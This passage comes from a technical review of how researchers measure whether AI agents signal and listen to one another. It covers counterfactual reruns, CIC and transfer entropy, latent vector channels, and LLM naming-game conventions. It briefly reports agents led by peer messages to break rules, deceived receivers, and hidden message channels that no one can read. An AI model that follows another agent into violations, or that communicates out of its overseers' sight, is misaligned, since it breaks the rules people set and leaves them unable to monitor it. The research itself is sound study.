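If new agents do better with a channel than without one, they are probably using it. If they do equally well without one, they may still use it when they have it, because agents without a channel can earn the same reward through a learned convention, such as always meeting at the north site.

Agents may also communicate without a channel. In the fruit and tool game, agents with memory but no messages chose correctly 88.5% of the time, compared with 84.8% for agents with neither. Bouchacourt and Baroni found that some agents used the decision to continue or stop as a signal. For instance, an agent might continue only if its first tool had a round end, and its partner could use this to choose. In an experiment by Jaques and colleagues, one agent moved only when it was going for an apple, so when it moved, others could tell that there were apples they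 couldn't see.

A receiver can also listen to a message and earn less reward as a result, for example by believing a lie. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures positive listening by how much reward rises when communication is enabled. This works when agents share goals and send useful messages, but it would miss a receiver that had been deceived.

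### Which measures are necessary or sufficient

Lowe and colleagues judged each metric by whether a positive result is sufficient to show signaling or listening, and whether it is necessary, meaning that the behavior always produces a positive result.

| Measure | Sufficient for signaling | Necessary for signaling | Sufficient for listening | Necessary for listening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker consistency | Yes | No | No | No |
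| Context independence | Yes | No | No | No |
| Message entropy | No | No | No | No |
| Inspecting which messages go with which situations | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Instantaneous coordination | No | No | Yes | No |
| Size of the network weights on incoming messages | No | No | No | Yes |
| Higher reward with a channel | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CIC | No | No | Yes | Yes |

A positive CIC doesn't show that the sender is signaling, because a receiver can obey a sender that speaks at random. If CIC covers only the receiver's next action, it can also be zero when the receiver is listening, because a message may change only what the receiver does later.

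Instantaneous coordination is sufficient to show listening only if nothing else could have affected both the message and the receiver's action. The forager that sees the food for itself gets a positive score without listening, so the judgment that the measure is sufficient is too generous. Lowe and colleagues themselves warn that listening is hard to detect without intervening. Language model agents have trouble meeting the condition because they often share a model, a prompt and a view of the same conversation.

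The test of network weights is even less useful for language models. A small network can't be affected by incoming messages if its weights on them are all 0. But in the matrix games, those weights were about as large as the weights on the payoffs, even though the agents mostly ignored the messages. A language model has no separate weights for messages, because it processes them with the same weights as the rest of its prompt.

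## How is influence measured when the messages are sentences?

To calculate CIC for an invented code, an experimenter gives the receiver every message the sender might have sent. This is impossible when the sender writes in English, because the number of possible messages is practically unlimited.

Sentences also make influence harder to measure, since agents can say the same thing in many ways and a sentence's tone or length alone can change a language model's answer. Because earlier messages usually stay in an agent's context, a message may have no effect on the next action but change one twenty turns later.

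### Rerunning the receiver with a different message

Since experimenters can't try every message, they try a sample. Language models make this easy. As *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) points out, anyone who wants to know what a model might have written in response to a different prompt can simply run it on that prompt. For a message between two agents, the procedure is as follows:

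1. Save everything in the receiver's context just before it acts, including its instructions, the task and the earlier conversation.
2. Collect replacement messages, for example by running the sender again in the same situation.
3. Put each replacement where the original message was, and leave the rest of the context alone.
4. Run the receiver and record how likely it is to give each answer. If the model doesn't reveal its probabilities, run it many times and count.
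5. Compare these probabilities across messages, and average over many situations as before.

If the sender produces K messages in situation s, the comparison can take the same form as CIC:

CIC(s) ≈ (1/K) Σₖ Σₐ p(a | s, mₖ) ln [ p(a | s, mₖ) / p̄(a | s) ]

where p̄(a | s) is the average probability of answer a over the K messages. Common messages automatically get more weight because the sender produces them more often. Synonyms cause no trouble, since two sentences that lead to the same answer probabilities contribute the same amount however they are worded.

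Using few messages makes the estimate of influence too low. When influence is weak, an estimate from K messages averages about (K − 1)/K of the true value, which is half with two messages and 90% with ten. Counting the receiver's answers over repeated runs, instead of reading off their probabilities, makes the estimate too high because chance differences look like influence. With 50 runs per message, the shares of runs that give a particular answer can differ by up to about 20 percentage points even if both messages have the same effect. Running the receiver twice as often on the original message and comparing the two halves of those runs shows how much difference to expect from chance.

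To measure delayed influence, the experimenter must also decide how to handle the messages that follow a replaced one. If the conversation continues from the replacement, the result includes effects that pass through other agents' replies. If the later messages stay as they were, it includes only the direct effect on the receiver. In either case, the experimenter should replace one message at a time, because silencing the sender from that point on would also measure the value of all its later messages. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), which tested agents with invented signals, replaced a single message with silence or with a signal that the same sender had sent at the same step of another episode. It then scored the receiver from the first step the message could affect until the end of the episode.

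### Two copies of one model

Rerunning the receiver takes more work than analyzing a log, but a log can be badly misleading when agents share a model. Suppose two copies of a model get the same yes-or-no questions, half of which they answer "yes", and each always gives the answer it considers most likely. For each question, one copy writes its answer in a message that is never delivered, and then the other copy answers. Their answers always match, so the log would suggest that the messages influenced the second copy, even though it never received them.

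The message matches the other copy's answer every time. The combinations "yes, yes" and "no, no" each occur in half of the rounds, so the mutual information between message and answer is

I(message; answer) = 2 × 0.5 log₂ [ 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5) ] = 1 bit

This is the highest possible value, even though there is no channel between the agents.

When the message does arrive, a receiver that ignores it and one that always follows it can produce identical logs. The last three columns show what happens when the experimenter uses a question the model answers "yes" to and delivers each message equally often.

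| Receiver | Information in the log | Answer after "yes" | Answer after "no" | Information with the question fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the message | 1 bit | Yes | Yes | 0 bits |
| Does what the message says | 1 bit | Yes | No | 1 bit |

Replacing the message removes the illusion, but the replacement has to come from outside the situation. Rerunning the sender would produce the same answer to the same question every time, so the sampled version of CIC would be 0 for both receivers.

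The apparent influence is weaker when the models answer less predictably. If each copy gives its preferred answer 90% of the time, the two match 82% of the time, and the dependence measured from the log is 0.32 bits. But the copies vary independently on any one question, so repeated runs of that question would show no dependence. A shuffling test should therefore shuffle messages only between runs of the same question. Shuffling them across questions would break the match that the questions create, and the unused channel would appear to have a significant effect.

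Using two different models may not solve the problem either, because they can find the same questions hard. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested copies of one model as observers of a teammate in the cooperative card game Hanabi. Some teammates were harder to judge than others, which alone would make three copies all go wrong 3.8 to 11.2 times as often as if their errors were independent. Some models also had a model-specific tendency to fail together. This raised the rate of joint errors by another 66% for Opus 5.5, but two less accurate models showed no such excess.

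### Choosing the replacement

If the receiver acts differently after a message is replaced, the original message had some effect, but the cause could be its content, its wording or the presence of extra text. Comparing different replacements helps to separate these explanations.

| Replacement | Explanation it can rule out | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | The receiver would have acted the same way anyway | Any text might have had this effect |
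| Random text of the same length | The effect came from the length of the prompt | The nonsense may have confused the receiver |
| A message from another run | The effect came from the sender's usual tone, length and format | Which part of the content mattered, and whether the original helped or the replacement did harm |
| A paraphrase | If the answer stays the same, the exact wording was responsible | Whether the message had any effect at all |
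| The same message with one fact changed | If the answer follows the new fact, the effect came from the topic or tone | Whether the agents developed the meaning themselves |

Irrelevant changes to the input can alter many answers. In *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026), receivers answered multiple-choice questions alone, then again with a message that another agent had written about a different question. The irrelevant message changed between 4.01% and 29.77% of answers, depending on the setup. Moving the answer options down one place changed between 6.69% and 75.20%. A count of changed answers is therefore weak evidence of communication unless an irrelevant message changes fewer answers.

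*SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) used such a control to test whether messages led agents to break rules. It saved a message from one agent, then gave the next agent either that message, no message or a neutral placebo in the same format. In teams of four, on tasks the agent could have completed within the rules on its own, the real message raised violations by 20.3 percentage points compared with no message and by 16.4 points compared with the placebo. The remaining 3.9 points came from receiving a message at all.

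Changing a single fact is the most specific test, but it also changes the wording. *Compared to What?* (2026) gives the example of changing a patient's gender in a prompt. The model's answer may depend on both the gender and how the prompt expresses it, such as through pronouns or an explicit label. A paraphrase provides a baseline for the effect of wording. Suppose a forager goes north 90% of the time after the original message, 86% after a paraphrase and 12% after a version with "south" in place of "north". Paraphrasing lowered the rate by 4 points, so nearly all of the 78-point drop comes from the changed fact.

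### Messages that correct errors and messages that spread them

Meng, Yu and colleagues (2026, *Social Circuits Behind Multi-Agent Echo Chambers*) reran receivers with and without a given message to find out when messages correct mistakes and when they reinforce them. The receivers were small open models choosing between two answers to questions that required combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. With Qwen3-4B, adding a message corrected the receiver's answer in 5.70% of cases and introduced an error in 1.20%, leaving about 93% of answers unchanged. With Gemma-3-4B, the messages lowered accuracy on average.

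These figures compare a message with no message, so some of the changes could come from the extra text. But random changes are unlikely to explain the whole pattern in Qwen3-4B. That model answered more than three quarters of such questions correctly on its own, so random changes would probably have made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct.

Meng and colleagues tested which parts of a message influence the agent that receives it. In their task, several agents share a passage that supports a wrong answer, and another agent has evidence for the right one. The receiver, Gemma-3-4B, answered correctly 89.65% of the time after the full message, 90.14% after the facts and reasoning alone, and only 52.22% after the suggested answer alone. So it wasn't simply adopting whatever answer another agent proposed.

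The receiver did not weigh the evidence well, though. The researchers gave it seven messages that all supported the same answer. When it had started with a wrong answer and the messages supported the right one, it almost always switched to the right one. The table shows how it responded when it had started with the right answer and the messages supported a wrong one.

| Seven messages | Right answers that became wrong |
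|---|---|
| The same message repeated | 6.25% |
| The same content rephrased | 73.19% |
| Different evidence from different senders | 95.14% |

Seven paraphrases thus had an effect much closer to the effect of seven separate pieces of evidence than to that of seven copies. This complicates using paraphrases as a control. Replacing the original with a paraphrase tests whether the wording matters, but a paraphrase added to the conversation can act as new support for the same claim.

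More discussion also both corrected and introduced more errors. In groups of three agents, the share of wrong answers that were corrected rose from 17.83% with two rounds to 43.50% with three, and the share of right answers that became wrong rose from 1.50% to 21.50%. Most of the agents in this task shared the misleading passage by design, so these rates don't show how often discussion spreads errors elsewhere.

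Meng and colleagues also looked for the message's effect inside the receiver. They recorded its activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, with the original message in its context. They then removed or scrambled the message and ran the receiver again, overwriting some of its activations with the recorded ones. If the receiver returns to its original answer, those activations are enough to produce the message's effect.

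On the Wikipedia questions, restoring the activations from the original message reproduced 97.81% of the answer changes in Gemma-3-4B and 96.73% in Qwen3-4B. Activations from a different message about the same question reproduced 41.07% and 55.06%. But the researchers replaced activations in six layers at the last token before the answer. By then the network has already used the message, so restoring its state there is close to restoring the answer itself.

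On the task with the misleading passage, which was designed to create echo chambers, replacing activations at earlier positions, between the message and the answer, reproduced only 16.39% of answer changes in Gemma-3-4B, 4.88% in Qwen3-8B and 1.33% in Qwen3-4B. The reruns are good evidence that messages changed answers, but how they did so on this task remains mostly unexplained.

### Messages that nobody can read

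Some systems let agents exchange internal states in place of text. Nobody can read such a message, so researchers have to judge it by its effects. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested a system in which one agent passes the stored results of its processing to another. They compared four conditions:

- no message;
- the sender's message about the current problem;
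- a message of similar length that the sender produced for another problem from the same test;
- a message that the receiver produced for itself with the same amount of computation.

The overall effect of a message is the effect of a message about another problem plus the additional effect of having the right message. The table gives changes in accuracy, in percentage points, on school arithmetic problems (GSM8K) and competition mathematics (MATH-500).

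| Test | Model | Right message, compared with none | Another problem's message, compared with none | Right message, compared with another problem's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-8B | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

Comparing results with and without the channel would have missed the influence in the first row, where receiving any message did harm but relevant content offset most of it. On MATH-500, the same comparison would have exaggerated the effect of the content, since more than half of the gain remained when the message was about a different problem. Messages about different problems from the same test may still have something useful in common, such as a way of approaching competition problems.

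A model may not need another agent to supply relevant content. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B did 2.00 points worse with the sender's message than with a message it wrote itself, although this difference could be due to chance. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B did 10.00 points better with the sender's message than with its own, and its own message helped no more than silence did. Comparing the sender's message with the model's own separates what another agent contributes from what a model gains just by writing, as does the writing-alone condition in the questionnaire study by Zheng, Luo and Luu.

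Zhang and Emu also measured how much the message changed the probabilities of the first token of the receiver's reply, and found that these changes were a poor guide to changes in accuracy. On MATH-500, accuracy improved even in some runs where those probabilities barely changed. A model that reasons at length before answering may start its reply the same way and diverge later, so a measure of influence should also cover the final answer.

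The estimates are uncertain because the MATH-500 results come from 60 problems for the smaller model and 40 for the larger, with one run of each. For the larger model, the 1.88 points from relevant content could be due to chance. The reversal between the two models on GSM8K is also a reason not to generalize from either.

*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger effects. A diffusion language model starts with a partly masked text and revises it repeatedly, whereas most language models write from left to right. The researchers trained a small add-on that let two such agents exchange four short vectors, then compared matching messages with messages from another example. The table gives the receiver's accuracy.

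| Task | No message | Matching message | Message from another example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of facts split between two agents | 8.6% | 72.9% | 9.3% |
| One agent knows which code to find, the other has the list | 9.8% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Science questions, with one of two supporting facts per agent | 72.6% | 80.8% | 46.8% |

In the chain task, the researchers also changed one of the sender's facts but not the receiver's information. The receiver changed its answer in 89.4% of cases and gave the answer that fitted the new fact in 72.9%. This rules out the explanation that the vectors merely put the receiver in a better state for answering questions.

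In the science result, the 34.0-point gap between matching and mismatched messages includes 25.8 points of harm from the mismatched messages, so matching messages improved on silence by only 8.2 points. The mismatched messages always came from a question with a different correct option, and the training encouraged messages that preserved the correct option. The receiver may therefore have been following a suggested answer without combining the two facts.

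The task with the list of codes shows why delayed effects matter. One agent has to send a request before the other can look up the code and reply. When the agents could exchange messages only once, at the end, accuracy fell to 10.8%. An experimenter who replaced the request but kept the original reply would find no effect on the final answer, even though the task is impossible without the request.

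These experiments show that the receivers used the content of the messages, but not that the agents could have developed the code themselves. Gazzaev and colleagues trained the channel separately for each task with the right answers available, and their first attempts to reuse it on other tasks brought no detectable benefit.

### When researchers have only a record of the conversation

Shuffling can replace rerunning the receiver if nothing else affects both the message and the action. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) used shuffling to test whether agents responded to strings of numbers with no assigned meaning. Pairs of agents running on the same model played four games in which each player chose whether to cooperate. Before choosing, each agent sent ten numbers. Some agents were told to send a message, others were told to output random numbers, and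 in a third condition a random number generator supplied the numbers.

For each combination of model, game, number format and the players' assigned personalities, the researchers calculated the mutual information between the most frequent number in a message and the receiver's choice. They compared it with 300 values from shuffled data. The shuffles moved an agent's whole sequence of messages from one run to another, which kept any gradual drift within a run intact. The table shows how many of the testable combinations gave a significant result.

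| Source of the numbers | Single-round games | Ten-round games |
|---|---|---|
| Agents told to send a message | 21 of 60 | 29 of 69 |
| Agents told to output random numbers | 23 of 57 | 12 of 63 |
| Random number generator | 0 of 53 | 3 of 61 |

Chance alone would produce about three significant results in each cell. Buscemi and colleagues regard the single-round games as the cleaner test because no history can affect both the message and the choice. They argue that only the received message varies between runs, so any dependence must come from that message.

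However, the test pooled data from both players in a pair, and the two may differ. A third of the combinations paired a cooperative agent with a selfish one. In the game Snowdrift, the most common exchange between such GPT-4o agents was a string of 3s from the cooperative agent and a string of 5s from the selfish one. The cooperative agent, which receives the 5s, tends to cooperate anyway, so receiving 5s would be correlated with cooperating in the pooled data even if the messages had no effect on either agent's choices.

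Shuffling messages between the two players would break this link and make it look significant. The published algorithm doesn't mention shuffling each player's messages separately. The random number generator would not reveal the problem, because its numbers don't depend on personality. Each condition included up to 32 combinations with mixed pairs, enough in principle to account for every significant result in the single-round games. Testing each player separately would reduce this risk, and replacing the numbers before rerunning the receiver would avoid it.

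Some exchanges show influence, but only on the next message. One agent sent the first ten Fibonacci numbers, and its partner replied with the same series, starting two places later and ending at 144. The two agents then made opposite choices. The numbers also had no stable meaning. In 18 of 50 mixed pairs playing Stag Hunt, one agent sent a string of 4s and the other sent a string of 3s. The cooperative agent then cooperated in nine of those runs and defected in the other nine. Buscemi and colleagues therefore conclude that receivers were sensitive to the messages, but they do not claim that the agents shared a code.

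Other methods work directly on ordinary conversation. Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, use a language model to measure how much one speaker's earlier messages help predict another's next message. They call the measure semantic transfer entropy (STE):

STE = average of log₂ p(x | own history, source, others) − log₂ p(x | own history, others)

Here x is the target speaker's next message, and the researchers divide by its length in tokens. For the second term, they stop the model from using the source's recent messages when it predicts the target's words. Everything else stays in place, including the target's earlier replies to the source. STE therefore leaves out influence that the target's own earlier messages already reflect.

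The method handles delayed influence by hiding all of the source's messages within a chosen number of turns. Goodall and colleagues tried windows of 1 to 25 turns on 300 human conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity. From the influence measured with each window, they subtracted the value they got after shuffling the order of the messages. They chose 16 turns, the smallest window that came within 5% of the highest value.

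In those conversations, the persuader's messages provided 1.70 bits per token about the other person's next message, compared with 0.05 bits in the opposite direction. A higher value doesn't indicate a better conversation. In counseling sessions, the flow from therapist to client was 1.62 bits per token in sessions that experts rated low quality and 0.76 in those they rated high quality.

STE measures how well one text predicts another, and Goodall and colleagues acknowledge that a shared topic or background could make texts predictive of each other without any influence. This problem is especially likely when agents share a prior. If two copies of a model comment on the same news story without seeing each other's posts, one post may still help predict the other because it shows how that model writes about the story.

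One of their own experiments shows that STE can be positive without any communication between agents. They generated 3,000 conversations between speakers whom the prompt described as flexible or rigid in their thinking. STE averaged 0.52 bits per token when the source was flexible and 0.46 when it was rigid, a difference in the expected direction. But GPT-5-nano wrote each conversation in a single response, including both speakers' lines, so no agent received a message from another.

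## When agents agree on a name, did they form a convention or recall one?

Researchers mostly use the naming game to study how a population settles on a convention. In this game, paired agents try to agree on a name. People, simple programs and language models can all play it, so their results are easy to compare.

### The naming game

Luc Steels published an early version of the naming game in 1995 to model how a vocabulary could organize itself. In 2006, Andrea Baronchelli, Steels and colleagues reduced it to a minimal form. Each agent starts with an empty list of names for one object. A randomly chosen speaker picks a name from its list, or invents one if the list is empty, and sends it to a randomly chosen hearer.

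- If the hearer already has that name, both agents delete every other name from their lists.
- If it doesn't, the hearer adds the name to its list.

The lists grow as names spread, then shrink as matches accumulate, until every agent's list holds only the same name. No agent sees the whole population or aims for general agreement. All names are equally good, so which one survives is random. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) notes that the number of pairings needed grows as N^{3/2}, where N is the number of agents, so a population four times as large needs about eight times as many pairings.

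People behaved similarly in two laboratory studies by Damon Centola, Baronchelli and others, which Bin Tareaf (2026) recounts in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*. In 2015, participants who met only in pairs and never saw the whole group still arrived at a common name. In 2018, a committed minority that always used a rival name overturned an established one once that minority made up between 21% and 25% of the group.

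### Consensus among language models

Flint Ashery and colleagues ran the game with populations of 24 agents, all using the same model. They tested Meta's Llama-2-70B, Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-70B, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Agents played in pairs, each picking one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't.

The prompt gave the rules, the letters in a new random order, and the agent's last five interactions with their payoffs. The agent's task was to make the choice that would maximize one player's score, and no points depended on agreement across the population.

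Matches were rare at first, and several letters were about equally popular. Then one letter quickly became dominant. Populations of every model except Llama 2 had a shared letter by the 15th population round. Populations of 200 agents also reached consensus, as did populations that could choose from the whole alphabet.

With the whole alphabet, however, the winner was always "A", which individual Llama-3 agents overwhelmingly preferred before interacting, so they had no need to negotiate. The set of ten letters left out "A". With that set, Claude and Llama 2 showed no significant preference in their first choices, but some letters still won more often than others.

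### Why unbiased agents favored one name

To trace this collective bias, the researchers reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M. None of the four models significantly favored either letter when its memory was empty. The table shows how often M won, the entropy of the winning letter across runs, and how many committed agents it took to overturn each letter.

| Model | Runs won by M | Entropy of winner | Agents needed to overturn M | Agents needed to overturn Q |
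|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 40 of 40 | 0 bits | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 40 of 40 | 0 bits | 10 of 24 (42%) | None |
| Llama-2-70B | 36 of 40 | 0.47 bits | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 of 40 | 0.93 bits | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |

The evidence for collective bias is strong for the three Llama models but weak for Claude, since 26 wins out of 40 could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.08). The result for Llama-3 with the letters F and J, where F won 24 of 40 runs, could also be due to chance.

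The bias came from how the models reacted to their memories. A Llama-3.1 agent that has failed to match twice, playing a different letter each time, chooses M next 84.8% of the time if its latest partner played M, but chooses Q only 45.1% of the time if its latest partner played Q. Averaged over the eight most likely memories, the third choice is M 56.3% of the time. Other agents then see M more often, which makes them more likely to choose it too.

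So the agents were unbiased only in that they had no preference before playing. They still shared a prior about how to respond to a history, but it had no effect until they had a history to respond to.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, confirmed that such reactions are enough to produce the result. For games with two words, they recorded how likely a model was to choose each word given every possible memory (1,365 of them when memory holds five interactions). Simulated agents that chose words using these probabilities behaved much like agents running the model. Interaction could amplify a model's initial preference, create one where there had been none, or reverse it. For instance, individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

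### How many agents can overturn a convention

For the last two columns of the table, Flint Ashery and colleagues started with a population whose memories contained only one letter, then added agents that always played the other. The letter that populations tended to settle on from scratch was usually also harder to replace. Claude's threshold was 21% for both letters, close to the human result, while Llama 2 needed a majority to overturn M. The Llama-3 figures aren't directly comparable with the rest because those populations had 48 agents with a memory of three interactions.

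The threshold thus depends on the model, the established name and the name the minority promotes. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern across larger sets of names. In Bin Tareaf's tests of smaller open models, the smallest successful minority ranged from 20% to 40% across seven models, and in two others even 40% was not enough.

### The dispute over data leakage

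Barrie and Törnberg raised two objections to the study. The first is that after an agent matches, the simulation code removes every name except the matched one from its list, as in the minimal naming game. They argue that picking that name again is then trivial.

In their reply, Flint Ashery and colleagues defend the rule as a standard part of the game. They add that the population's convergence on one name needs explaining, rather than agreement within a pair, because many pairs first agree on different names.

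That describes the problem fairly, but it doesn't show that populations would converge without trimming. The 2025 study by Flint and colleagues is better evidence. Its agents forgot their oldest interaction when their memory was full, but they could still choose either word every time, and nearly all populations converged. Agreeing is easier with two words than with ten, but Bin Tareaf used ten names and a five-interaction memory, and described no trimming rule. Ten of the twelve models still usually formed a convention. Trimming may speed up agreement, but these results suggest that it isn't necessary.

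The second objection is data leakage, the possibility that the models were repeating results from their training data. Barrie and Törnberg gave each of 14 models the game's rules ten times and asked whether the setup resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. They predicted convergence less reliably, though many still predicted it.

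Language models can often infer what a simulation study is testing. In *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), six models read the instructions from 576 simulation studies and correctly inferred the goal in 65.2% of cases. They recognized classic games especially easily.

Familiarity with a game can also distort how a model plays it. Bin Tareaf tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player offers a share of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. People often reject offers below about a third. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that rejecting an offer earned 40 points, which made it worth rejecting anything lower. Only one of twelve models set its threshold correctly. Qwen3-32B rejected offers of 10 to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, as if it were following the human pattern rather than the new payoffs.

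A model has less to copy in the naming game. It could learn from the literature that players converge, but not whether to choose Q or M. Flint Ashery and colleagues say they chose a game with equivalent options partly for this reason.

### Which replies answer the objection

Their reply makes four more specific points, which answer different parts of the objection.

**The models treated the game as having one partner.** Their predictions of "global" convergence therefore probably meant only that the two players would keep matching. This weakens the claim that the models were reproducing a known result about populations, but it doesn't rule out that they used training data about how to play with a partner.

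GPT-4.1 predicted that players would keep the first choice that worked. If players in a population did this, they would not reach consensus, because some pairs would be stuck with Q and others with M.

A more flexible rule would fail too. Suppose agents repeat a name after a match and take their partner's name after a mismatch. When an agent with Q meets one with M, they swap names, so the number of agents with each name never changes, and a population split 12 to 12 would stay that way.

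Llama-3.1 agents came close to this rule after their first interaction. They repeated a successful name 99.4% of the time and switched after a failure 97.3% of the time. Consensus had to come from the exceptions, especially once agents had more to remember. An agent that had matched on M and then met a partner with Q kept M 15.9% of the time, while an agent that had matched on Q and then met a partner with M kept Q only 6.4% of the time. This is a good answer to Barrie and Törnberg, because the move the models described as best doesn't explain the outcome.

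**Minorities overturned settled conventions.** If agents were following a script that ended with a particular letter, a few dissenters shouldn't have changed the outcome. The reversals show that agents responded to what their partners did. However, a player who understood coordination games would also switch after enough failures, so the reversals rule out a fixed script but not the use of prior knowledge.

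Llama-3.1 populations that started with everyone on Q moved to M without any committed agents. This is evidence against one kind of recall, because a model reproducing the textbook result would have stayed with the established letter. It is also evidence that the agents shared a strong prior favoring M.

Agents can recognize a game and still form a convention in it. The two friends choosing between Luigi's and Fabio's know that they need to coordinate, and Lewis's definition requires such knowledge. Barrie and Törnberg themselves mention that economics students reach equilibrium in coordination games more often than other people. Knowing the game helps the students coordinate, but if the options are equivalent, it doesn't determine which one they choose.

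Data leakage is therefore a serious problem for the claim that language models discovered by themselves how to coordinate, but a much smaller one for the claim that a population's interactions determined its name. Anagnou and Salge (*In Search of Machine Normativity*, 2026) also point out that the experimenters told agents that matching earned points, so the study shows that models can sustain a convention when given a reason to, but not which conventions they would form without one.

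### Do independent populations settle on different names?

To find out where a name came from, experimenters need to compare populations. Three explanations make different predictions about populations that run on the same model:

| Explanation | Do separate populations choose different names? | Can early events change the winner? | Do members of different populations mismatch when they first meet? |
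|---|---|---|---|
| Agents favor the same name from the start | No | No | No |
| Agents react to their memories in ways that favor one name | Sometimes in small populations, rarely in large ones | Less as the population grows | Only if their populations chose different names |
| Chance events early on decide between equal names | Yes | Yes | Often |

Letters suit the first comparison because none is better than another, whereas a model may favor one opinion before any discussion begins. By this test, Claude's choice between Q and M depended heavily on interaction, with an entropy of 0.93 bits out of a possible 1, compared with 0 bits for Llama-3 and Llama-3.1.

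The speed of convergence can also help show whether agents formed a convention or recalled one. Bin Tareaf first showed all agents the ten names in the same order, which made it easy to coordinate. Flint Ashery and colleagues had avoided this by shuffling the letters. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own order, seven of eight models still converged in every run but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. The eighth converged in two runs of three. Agents were still at least twice as fast as a simple-rule version of the game, which Bin Tareaf attributes to a shared prior over the names.

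Population size also affects which name wins. In the study by Flint and colleagues, GPT-4o populations choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 63%, 72%, 98% and finally 100% of runs as population size increased, and the entropy of the winner fell from 0.95 bits to 0. A few chance matches can decide the outcome in a small population, but they average out in a large one, so the model's slight tendencies determine the winner. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

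Anagnou and Salge conclude that the same kind of agreement can be a norm in a small population but not in a large one. They require that similar populations reach different outcomes, while Lewis's definition requires only that a rival would have sustained itself if people had been following it. For Llama-3, Q lost all 40 runs but persisted when a population started with it, so M passes Lewis's test and fails Anagnou and Salge's. For Llama-3.1, M fails both tests because Q didn't persist. Lewis's test is the better guide to what keeps a convention going, but Anagnou and Salge's stricter test is more useful for deciding whether the population formed the convention itself.

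### Does history change the outcome?

Different winners in different runs suggest that history matters. An experimenter could test this directly by forcing the first ten pairings to match on Q in half of the runs and on M in the other half, then letting the agents play freely. If the letter with the head start wins 80% of the time in each half, the head start provides 1 − H(0.8) ≈ 0.28 bits of information about the winner. If M wins equally often in both halves, the head start provides no information about the winner.

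The stability tests by Flint Ashery and colleagues are an extreme version of this. They filled every agent's memory with the same letter, either Q or M. Populations of Llama-2, Llama-3 and Claude agents kept the letter they started with, so history determined the outcome. Llama-3.1 populations ended with M in both cases. The tests used only a handful of runs per model. They show that most of the models could sustain either letter, but giving one letter a smaller initial advantage would better test how much ordinary early events matter.

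Anagnou and Salge also suggest removing agents' ability to reward or punish one another. In the naming game, an experimenter could replace the partner's letter with a random one when reporting each result. If the agents still converged on M, they wouldn't have needed information about one another's choices to do so.

### Do members of different populations miscoordinate when mixed?

If two populations have different conventions, their members should do well at home and badly with each other. *ConventionPlay* (2026), which trains agents to work with unfamiliar partners, uses this idea to identify conventions. It records the score of every pairing in a cross-play matrix:

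Xᵢⱼ = J(πᵢ, πⱼ)

where J is the joint score when an agent with policy πᵢ plays one with policy πⱼ. To adapt this to populations, an experimenter could let i and j stand for separate populations, and compare scores within populations (i = j) with scores between them (i ≠ j).

In the runs with Q and M, each Claude population settled on M with a probability of about 0.65, so members of two such populations would match on first meeting about 55% of the time (0.65² + 0.35²). Members of the same population would match almost every time. Members of two Llama-3 populations would also match, since both populations would use M.

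Both populations should use the same model. Flint and colleagues found that Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her" over "his", while GPT and Llama populations settled on "his". Mixing those models would produce mismatches that came from the models rather than from conventions the populations had formed. The test should also either count only the first encounter or freeze the agents' memories, because agents quickly adapt to a new partner.

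For single letters, mixing reveals little more than comparing the winners would. It is more useful for conventions that are hard to identify by inspection, such as ways of describing ambiguous figures. The tangram experiment by Jones and colleagues comes close to such a test. Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of humans each did well, but mixed pairs did not. In a second experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 to use short descriptions based on analogies, as people do. Mixed pairs then wrote messages of human length but were still less accurate than human pairs.

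However, each mixed pair combined two kinds of partner rather than two partners of the same kind with separate histories. A cleaner test would let two pairs of GPT-5 agents develop their descriptions separately and then exchange partners. If accuracy fell toward its starting level after the exchange, their success would have depended on a history the new partners didn't share. If it stayed high, they would have found descriptions that any copy of GPT-5 could understand.

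*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) varied the share of agents in mixed groups of humans and agents whose members described things to one another. When there were only a few agents, they adapted to the humans and helped them agree, while a large majority of agents drew the group toward their own descriptions. At intermediate shares, neither side fully adapted and agreement became unstable.

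### Languages made of invented words

Another way to reduce recall is to use words that the models can't have seen paired with their meanings. Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024), in *Searching for Structure*, had pairs of Llama-3-70B agents communicate about colored shapes. Each of the 27 possible pictures showed one, two or three copies of one of three shapes, in one of three colors. Before each simulation, the researchers gave every picture a name made of random syllables, such as "watopo" or "nafa".

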